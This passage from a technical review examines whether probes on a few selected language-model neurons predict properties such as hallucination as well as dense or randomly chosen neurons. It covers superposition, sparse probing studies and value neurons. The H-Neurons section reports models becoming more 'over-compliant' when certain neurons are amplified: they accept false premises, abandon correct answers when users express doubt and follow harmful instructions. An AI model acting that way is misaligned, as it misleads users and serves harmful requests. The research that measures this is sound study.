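With 4,096 features of which ten matter, the first expression is about 49 times the second, though the bounds leave out constant factors. The gap comes from the labels. If rotation-invariant methods were given the true probability for each example instead of a hard class label, they could recover the weights exactly. Probing datasets almost always have hard labels.

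These results depend on the relevant features being few in the coordinates the researcher uses. If those coordinates were randomly rotated, ridge would do exactly as well as before, but the lasso would lose its advantage. A researcher who selects units therefore assumes both that the property has few causes and that the chosen coordinates line up with them.

Rescaling each unit to unit variance, as Vankadaru and colleagues do, can bring a weaker form of this bet into ridge. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1. Rescaling makes the variances equal, so ridge treats the two units alike. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives both new coordinates a variance of 50.5, so rescaling divides them by the same number. The standard deviation of the activations is still ten times as large along one of the original directions as along the other, and ridge shrinks the probe more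 along the direction with less variance. The predictions therefore depend on the axes used for rescaling. Rescaling with the full covariance matrix, rather than one unit at a time, would avoid this.

### Which axes the architecture singles out

Some parts of a transformer have axes that matter to the computation. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the inputs (1, −1) to two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because rotating the neurons changes what the layer computes, researchers say that neurons form a privileged basis.

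The residual stream has no such axes in principle. Attention and MLP layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and applying the opposite rotation to the matrices would give a model with identical outputs but different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that we should then expect a feature to contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, this is 1/64, as in the example above.

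Real residual streams don't quite behave this way. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if features point in random directions. The measured values were far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations brought them down to almost exactly 3.

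To find the cause, they made the normalisation layers independent of the axes, but the outliers remained. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had no special axes (no "privileged basis"). That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause, because it scales the update of each parameter separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Training a small model with plain gradient descent instead of Adam eliminated the privileged basis.

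The outlier coordinates mainly cause a scaling problem for probes, because a ridge penalty on raw activations favours them. Their size is not evidence that they carry the property of interest, and there is still no known reason to treat the other coordinates, at least 95% of the total, as individually meaningful.

### Superposition and interference

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that this happens because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving features directions that are almost but not quite at right angles. This works if each feature is rarely active. (The literature calls such features "sparse", which has nothing to do with how many weights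 a probe has.)

They demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a readout along either neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72^\circ = 0.31$ even though the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference. Readouts along the other two directions give −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero.

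The arrangement that minimises errors depends on how often features are active on the same token. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens overlap on one token in 10,000, so sharing dimensions causes few errors. Two common features would overlap much more often, and errors on important features raise the loss most. We would therefore expect common and important features to get their own dimensions, which in an MLP layer may be single neurons, while rare ones share. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy models with 1,000 features represented more frequent features better, and stored most features either at nearly full strength or hardly at all. This is evidence about which features a network keeps, but only indirect evidence about which get their own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over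 to real networks.

AUROC can hide the effect of interference on a one-neuron probe. Suppose a neuron responds equally to 20 unrelated features, each active on 1% of tokens, and only one is the target. The other 19 activate the neuron on about 17% of the tokens where the target is absent. The neuron's AUROC is still 0.92 because it is silent on most negatives, but only about 5% of the tokens that activate it contain the target. If all the negatives were tokens containing at least one of the other 19 features, the neuron would be nearly useless as a probe.

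Using a few more neurons solves the problem. If five neurons all respond to the target, and each also responds to 19 other features that none of the others respond to, all five are active together on only about 0.016% of the negatives. Superposition is therefore a reason not to rely on one neuron, but it doesn't imply that a probe needs thousands. Whether it does depends on how many neurons the network uses for each feature.

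### Are neurons a good basis in practice?

For several years, the usual view was that individual neurons are not good units of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cited polysemantic neurons as a reason to learn new directions, and *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* said that interpretable features are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons". *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also argues that learned features are better units of analysis than neurons.

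Work from 2026 has considerably strengthened the case for using neurons as the units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Transluce and Stanford, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of its effect on the model's preference. They then kept the top-scoring units, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained.

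Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. The outputs are the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so this comparison is close to a direct test of whether the coordinates matter. Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis explains the difference. With a better method of scoring units, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and disabling only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

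They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 high-scoring ones, and these fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of a set of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than a probe's accuracy would be, although the tasks were narrow and the prompts were short and uniform.

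Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) followed up by examining 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer while activating only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. Many of the features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These copies were almost absent near the start of Gemma 3 4B, but about two thirds of the way through the model they made up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of feature activations. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Removing the contributions of the copies that matched known arithmetic neurons in Llama 3.1 8B cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

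In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the whole range of activation. This matters for linear probes because a probe multiplies its weight by every activation, large or small, so it also uses the weaker activations that are harder to interpret. The encoding of the colour red was shared across neurons, as Gemma 3 4B represented it with three polysemantic neurons and no dedicated one.

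They also trained probes to detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. Probes on neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated a chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The neuron result is what one would expect from the neuron shared by 20 features, which can rank examples well without representing the property specifically.

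How closely features align with coordinates depends partly on training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their circuits often contained neurons, and even residual-stream coordinates, that matched natural concepts, but the sparser models were less capable.

### From encoding to the choice of penalty

For a probe on the residual stream, the theory fairly clearly favours ridge or a difference of means as the default. There is generally no reason to expect a feature to be concentrated in a few coordinates, so selecting coordinates there discards signal, with no principled reason to expect that it will isolate the feature's cause. A researcher who wants a sparse probe would do better to change the basis first, for instance to sparse autoencoder latents, and then select.

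For MLP neurons, selection is a reasonable hypothesis, but a small circuit doesn't guarantee a good sparse probe. A circuit contains the units that produce one behaviour on one kind of prompt, but a probe for false answers has to work on questions about medicine, geography and sport with a single fixed set of weights. If only 50 neurons matter on any one question, but a different 50 matter in each of 40 subject areas, the probe needs 2,000 non-zero weights to cover them all, even though each computation is sparse.

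A probe's weights depend on the noise as well as on where the signal is. Suppose one neuron's average activation differs by 1 between the classes, while a second neuron's average is the same in both. The two neurons share noise with variance 1, and each also has independent noise with variance 0.1. The first neuron alone has an AUROC of 0.75 and the second alone has 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.94. The second neuron therefore gets a large weight even though it doesn't encode the property, and a method that ranks neurons one at a time would drop it.

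## How well do a few selected neurons predict a property?

Studies so far have found that sparse probes need anywhere from one unit to about a thousand. The results at the low end are the best evidence for selecting a few units.

### The sentiment neuron and early rankings

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent language model on Amazon product reviews. The training data had no sentiment labels, but one of the model's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews with about 92% accuracy, within one percentage point of a classifier that used all 4,096.

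Other researchers then searched for such units systematically. In 2019, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their weights in a probe with an L1 penalty. In 2020, Lucas Torroba Hennigen, Adina Williams and Ryan Cotterell searched word representations for small groups of dimensions that together encode a grammatical property, and found that a few were usually enough.

Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out in 2021 that a probe's score on ten neurons selected from such a ranking depends both on how good the selection is and on how well the classifier uses the neurons. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the ranking or the classifier is poor.

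### More than 100 features in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues solved the selection exactly for small $k$, partly to avoid this problem. In 2023, they probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models that share the same training data. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Each probe was limited to the neurons in one layer, which number between 2,048 and 16,384 depending on the model. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, capitalisation, compound words and the occupations of people named in the text.

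They considered five ways to choose the neurons:

| Method | Which neurons it keeps | Allows for overlap between neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Those whose average activation differs most between the classes | No |
| Mutual information | Those whose activation reveals most about the label | No |
| L1 weights | Those with the largest weights in an L1-penalized probe | Yes |
| Adaptive thresholding | Those with the largest weights after repeated retraining on fewer and fewer neurons | Yes |
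| Optimal sparse probing | The set of $k$ that provably fits best | Yes |

They recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$, and the optimal search when a researcher needs a guarantee. In practice, the last two methods first discarded the neurons with small mean differences, so the proof of optimality covers only the neurons that remained. This step would probably discard a neuron that is useful only because it cancels another neuron's noise.

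Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really have the feature) with recall (the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The number of neurons needed varied widely across properties. A single neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, while detecting false statements took far more. On a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences, probes with few neurons did poorly, and adding neurons kept helping until about $k = 1{,}024$, where the best layer reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a dedicated "falsehood" neuron, but they suspect that the large probe instead detected a pattern of confusion caused by an unexpected completion. Word prefixes and suffixes also needed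 a dense probe, which they attribute to a token's embedding already containing this information, so that the model gains little by dedicating neurons to it.

A neuron can have a high F1 for the labelled feature and still respond to other features. Titles accounted for fewer than half of the title neuron's activations, and the rest were section headings. The negative examples were mostly random tokens and included too few section headings to lower the score much.

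Needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition either. A probe for "athlete" may need one neuron for each sport because the label is broad. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the neurons are active on different people. But a probe for a narrow label such as "living female soccer player" could need three separate neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer, which would all be active on the same people, as neurons in superposition would be. The best $k$ therefore depends on the researcher's choice of label as well as on the model.

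### Shared neurons in early layers, dedicated ones in the middle

The compound-word experiment shows how a few neurons can represent a feature that none of them represents alone. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 snippets ending in the compound and 8,000 ending in a word pair that shared only one word with it. Many individual neurons in the early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in ordinary text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

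The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations in the sample. Each neuron also responded to many other phrases, but mostly not to the same ones, as in the earlier example of superposition with five neurons.

They also tested whether neurons predict the compounds better than arbitrary directions do. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix and compared the 50 best coordinates of the result with the layer's 50 best neurons. The neurons predicted the compounds better. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also had high F1 scores, so a sparse probe that keeps only the best few would leave out neurons that also carry information about the compound.

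Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to the context of a whole passage. To find them, the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

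Some experiments also tested whether the model depends on these neurons. Setting the French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, disabling one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be an excellent predictor even if the model barely depends on it. Disabling single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by these properties. The model may have computed the facts earlier or stored them redundantly.

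Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that any neuron has exactly one meaning. The French neuron also activated on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons did not activate on comments. Ruling out rare additional meanings would require searching billions of tokens.

Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, but not for every feature. The number needed fell with scale for programming languages and facts about people, but changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. One likely reason for the overall trend is that larger models learn rarer features and can dedicate neurons to them. Another may be that the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, which makes a close match to any given label more likely. But larger models can also split a broad feature into narrower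 ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the larger model.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

The failure to find a falsehood neuron makes it more surprising that, in December 2025, Gao and colleagues could predict hallucinations from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. They didn't use raw activations. Instead, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to its layer's output. In the notation used for MLP layers above, the score of neuron $j$ on one token is

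$$c_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert W_{2,j} \rVert}{\lVert W_2\, a \rVert}$$

where $W_{2,j}$ is the column of $W_2$ that the neuron multiplies. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.5 has a score of 0.1 if the whole layer's output has length 10. The score measures only size. It is the same whether the activation is positive or negative, and because the neurons' contributions partly cancel, the scores don't add up to one.

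To build the training set, the researchers sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that stated the model's answer. The researchers then averaged each neuron's scores separately over the answer tokens and the remaining tokens. They used the answer tokens of wrong answers as positive examples and all other tokens as negatives. This was meant to exclude neurons that are active throughout a response.

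The H-Neurons study fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to the scores from all layers at once. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, which contribute more during hallucinations. The study chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's own performance on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, with the selected neurons suppressed. This second term does not measure how well the probe predicts, and it favours sets of neurons that the model can do without, which will often be small. The share of neurons kept is therefore not a reliable measure of how many neurons carry information about hallucinations.

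For the tests, they sampled one answer per question, without filtering for consistency. The table shows the accuracy of probes on the selected neurons, then that of probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Neurons kept | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
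|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
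| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons outperformed the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by an average of 12 to 19 percentage points depending on the dataset. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where the selected neurons did worse than both the random ones and chance. The high scores elsewhere in that column may reflect an easier task. A model that doesn't hallucinate about an invented medicine will presumably say it doesn't know the medicine, and distinguishing an admission of ignorance from a confident answer may not require detecting falsehood.

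Of the roughly 459,000 neurons in each model (32 layers of 14,336), the probes kept about 160 in Mistral-7B and about ten in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama neurons were chosen on trivia questions, yet the probe reached 66% accuracy on biomedical questions, which is good evidence that selection can find a signal that generalises. Without retraining, the probes also predicted hallucinations in the base models (the versions from before instruction tuning) well above chance on all three question sets tested.

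Matching the size of the random sets makes the comparison fair, but the baseline is weak because ten neurons drawn from 458,752 will rarely include a strong predictor. A researcher who has already recorded every neuron could just as easily use a thousand random ones. The comparison also lacks a pooled probe over all the neurons, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by selecting a few. It doesn't show whether a second fit would select the same neurons either, which later researchers examined.

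These results don't directly contradict the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a probe needed 1,024 neurons to detect false statements. Their study gave smaller models ready-made statements and probed one layer at a time, while Gao and colleagues studied answers the models wrote and selected neurons from every layer. The 1,024-neuron probe reached 90% accuracy, and the H-Neurons reached 70% to 84% on TriviaQA.

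### Scaling the H-Neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model answered. They measured four kinds of "over-compliance", as they call it: answering questions with false premises, accepting false information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user expresses doubt, and following harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by roughly 7 to 9 points.

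Compliance didn't always change steadily as the factor increased. Some models became less compliant at intermediate settings, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubting users more often at first, then less often. The researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. The experiment gives some evidence that the neurons play a causal role, but the main tests don't scale an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the H-Neurons. The probe learned to predict wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions, but the tests measure compliance instead of the rate of those errors. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

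### Predicting success from 1% of the residual stream

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) makes a similar claim about another property, a model's chance of eventually answering a problem correctly. The paper examines whether the model's activations predict this expected outcome, which is called the value of a state in reinforcement learning.

Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it isn't linear. It reads the residual stream at one layer and outputs a predicted value $V$. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction learns to match the next one and only the last learns from the actual result. If $s_t$ is the text after $t$ generated tokens and $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, training minimises the sum of the squared errors

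$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_{\text{final}} = r - V(s_T)$$

where $\gamma$ is just below 1.

To test for sparsity, Xu and colleagues scored each input coordinate by the sum of its absolute weights into the probe's hidden layer. They removed the lowest-scoring coordinates step by step and measured how well the probe predicted, from the problem alone, whether the model would solve it. In early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC on two sets of maths problems didn't fall significantly. They found similar curves for coding and instruction-following tasks and for Llama and Phi models. They describe the remaining "value neurons" as less than 1% of the total, but the smallest sets in their published settings contain 1%, or about 51 of the Qwen model's 5,120 coordinates.

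A flat curve is less impressive if the AUROC is low to begin with. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 before the model began its answer, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state and 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. When applied at the end of a completed answer, the probes mostly had AUROCs above 0.8.

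The value probe's advantage over the full linear probe isn't evidence that selection helps, because the value probe was also nonlinear and trained differently, and Xu and colleagues reported its AUROC at the best pruning ratio for each case. A fair test would compare the same probe with and without pruning, choosing the ratio on separate data.

### Are these coordinates the right units?

Xu and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, which in principle has no privileged basis. They give two theoretical reasons to expect sparsity anyway. First, predicting a yes-or-no outcome requires only a single number, the log-likelihood ratio between success and failure. Second, according to the superposition hypothesis, frequent and important features tend to get dedicated representations.

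Neither reason implies that the information should be in a few coordinates, because a single number or a feature with its own direction can be spread over the entire stream.

The interventions are stronger evidence that the selected coordinates matter. Xu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems and set 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

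| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons at layer 2 had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one benchmark and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The researchers suggest that these neurons may be specific to reward. Another possible explanation is that solving a maths problem takes many steps, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error than it does in a short factual answer.

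The stream's outlier coordinates are another concern, because zeroing a coordinate that is normally large changes the stream drastically. In tests at layer 2, removing coordinates that other researchers had identified as outliers did much less damage than removing the value neurons. The largest loss from removing outliers was 11.4 percentage points. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Xu and colleagues still list it as a possible confound. They also haven't established whether probes trained on different sets of generated answers select the same coordinates. However, the base Qwen model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning shared about 16 of the 36 selected coordinates per layer, while random selection would produce less than one.

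Xu and colleagues identified a second group, "dopamine neurons", that predict how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. The name comes from brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. Using a probe for these changes to help choose between four candidate next steps raised average accuracy on the maths problems from 66.1% with random choice to 72.3%. But the researchers don't say they pruned this probe, so the gain doesn't show that a few neurons would have been enough.

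The pruning curves are the main evidence that a few coordinates carry the prediction, but unlike the interventions, they don't compare the value neurons with random coordinates. The curves could also stay flat down to 1% if the coordinates held noisy copies of one cue, since any ten copies would predict almost as well as the whole layer. The 51 coordinates left after pruning would then predict no better than 51 chosen at random.

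## Do randomly chosen neurons predict as well as selected ones?

A probe on a few selected neurons can predict a property well, but a probe on randomly chosen neurons might do the same. To measure what selection adds, researchers train the same kind of probe on $k$ selected neurons and on $k$ random ones, then compare the two at different values of $k$. In two 2026 studies that did this for hallucinations, selection helped most when $k$ was small, and random sets did about as well once $k$ was large enough.

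### Five hundred random neurons on medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues gave about 21,000 questions to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are medical models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general one. The questions came from two multiple-choice exam datasets and two versions of PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research.

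Their probe read one MLP layer just after the model had processed the prompt. They ranked the layer's neurons by individual AUROC, trained a ridge-penalized logistic probe on the top $k$, and compared it with probes on $k$ random neurons from the same layer. The selected neurons did clearly better only below about $k = 50$, and the AUROCs of the two groups met near $k = 300$. Both peaked between about 300 and 750 neurons and then declined. The table shows the AUROCs, including those of a lasso probe that could choose from the whole layer.

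| Model | Neurons in layer | Best selected set | 500 random neurons | Lasso (neurons kept) | Full layer, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 14,336 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.804 (3,806) | 0.769 |
| Meditron | 11,008 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.800 (1,619) | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 11,008 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.766 (1,767) | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1 | 14,336 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.854 (3,046) | 0.815 |

A random set of 500 neurons, less than 5% of a layer, did better than the full layer in every model and came within 0.007 of the best selected set.

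The lasso kept between 15% and 27% of the neurons, which Vankadaru and colleagues treat as an estimate of how many the probe needs. The true number must be lower, because 500 random neurons did about as well. The number a lasso keeps mostly reflects the strength of its penalty, and the lasso that selected the H-Neurons kept a far smaller share.

Vankadaru and colleagues also report that low-dimensional random projections preserve most of the performance. A random projection replaces the neurons with a small number of random weighted sums of all of them. The first principal component alone, which is the direction along which the activations vary most, gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79.

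### What the medical probes may have detected

Some of this redundancy may come from combining four sets of questions. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% and 57% of the questions in the two exam sets, but on only 4.5% of those in the larger, automatically generated version of PubMedQA. A detector that used only the set each question came from could therefore do quite well. Based on the published counts, its AUROC would be about 0.72 for BioMistral, 0.77 for Meditron, 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA and 0.67 for Llama-3.1.

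For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, randomly chosen neurons predict hallucinations almost as well as the probes do. Their AUROC is also nearly identical to that of the first principal component, which was 0.774 for Meditron and 0.763 for PMC-LLaMA. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested these two models' detectors within a single set of exam questions, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.61. Multiple-choice questions look very different from yes-or-no questions, and this difference probably affects thousands of neurons. Any few hundred of those neurons would then be enough to identify the format, and the format would predict hallucinations.

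Llama-3.1 provides better evidence. Its detectors had AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.785 within the two exam sets, so they detected more than the source of the question. But the published curves for selected and random neurons combine all the questions, so they don't show whether 500 random neurons would still match the selected ones within one set.

### Selected and random neurons from every layer

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared selected and random neurons on general-knowledge questions that models answered in their own words. They used Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and recorded the neurons at the last token of the prompt. Their score for neuron $j$ is

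$$R_j = \left|\,\bar\delta_j^{\text{hallucinated}} - \bar\delta_j^{\text{truthful}}\right| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert$$

where $\delta_j$ is the neuron's final activation minus its gate value before the nonlinearity, and $w_j$ is the vector through which the neuron writes to the residual stream. The score is a difference of means, scaled by how strongly the neuron can affect the stream.

They ranked all the neurons in each model using 8,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, to questions from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. They then kept as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, about 4,000. The table shows the AUROCs of linear probes trained and tested on separate examples from this dataset.

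| Features | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Residual stream at the final layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Neurons with low scores but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Neurons with the lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets did slightly better than the selected ones, although for Mistral the difference is small enough to call a tie. But the 4,000 lowest-scoring neurons were almost useless. This is partly by construction, because a neuron gets a low score when its average activation is nearly the same in both classes. A random set does well because it includes neurons from across the range of scores.

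The comparison with the residual stream is uneven because the random neurons came from all the layers, while the residual-stream probe read only the last one, which may not be the best. Derogar Odolou and colleagues partly corrected for this by finding the best layer for the residual stream and selecting neurons only from layers up to that one. With nonlinear probes, the selected neurons' advantage on TriviaQA was then only 0.002 to 0.010.

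The random neurons may also have beaten the selected ones because they covered the middle layers better. The selected neurons were mostly in the upper layers, where many may carry overlapping information. In five of six tests on other datasets, linear probes did best when selection was limited to the first half or three quarters of the layers.

A second experiment removed this difference. For each of seven set sizes from 4 to 256, Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 random sets with as many neurons from each layer as the selected set. They used the CounterFact ranking to select neurons but trained and tested the probes on two other datasets. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, and their lead was largest for the smallest sets. A probe on 16 selected neurons outperformed a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream.

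This is better evidence for selection than the medical study, because the neurons were useful on questions that weren't used to choose them. The results were weaker on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. There, selected neurons predicted better than random ones with up to 64 neurons for Mistral and slightly better with up to 128 for Llama, but never for Qwen. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so small differences on it are unreliable.

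### Redundancy in earlier studies

Earlier research found that one set of neurons can often replace another. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, estimated how much a small change in each neuron's activation would change the probability of each possible answer. They studied "skill neurons", whose behaviour predicts the right answer on a task. They ranked the 352,256 neurons of Llama2-7B, divided the list into sets of 64, and used a vote within each set to predict the answer. On six tasks, accuracy declined only gradually from the top of the list to the bottom, and even the lowest-ranked sets did better than guessing.

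The skill-neuron experiment probably exaggerates the redundancy because it used gradients instead of activations. The gradient of an answer's probability contains that probability as a factor, so every neuron's gradient carries some information about which answer the model gives the highest probability.

Image models show a similar pattern with ordinary activations. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier. A probe trained on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten classes.

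The share of neurons needed depended on the task. A random 10% of the neurons was enough to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy with ten classes, but distinguishing 102 kinds of flower took about 80% of the neurons. A probe for a single yes-or-no property, such as hallucination, is therefore likely to be an easy case for random sets. The share needed also depended on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with only eight neurons in that layer, a probe needed about 90% of them.

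They also found that random neurons clearly outperformed random projections onto the same number of dimensions. If all the neurons were equally good copies of a few signals, the two should perform about equally well. Individual neurons in this layer therefore seem more useful than arbitrary mixtures of them, even though no particular neuron is essential.

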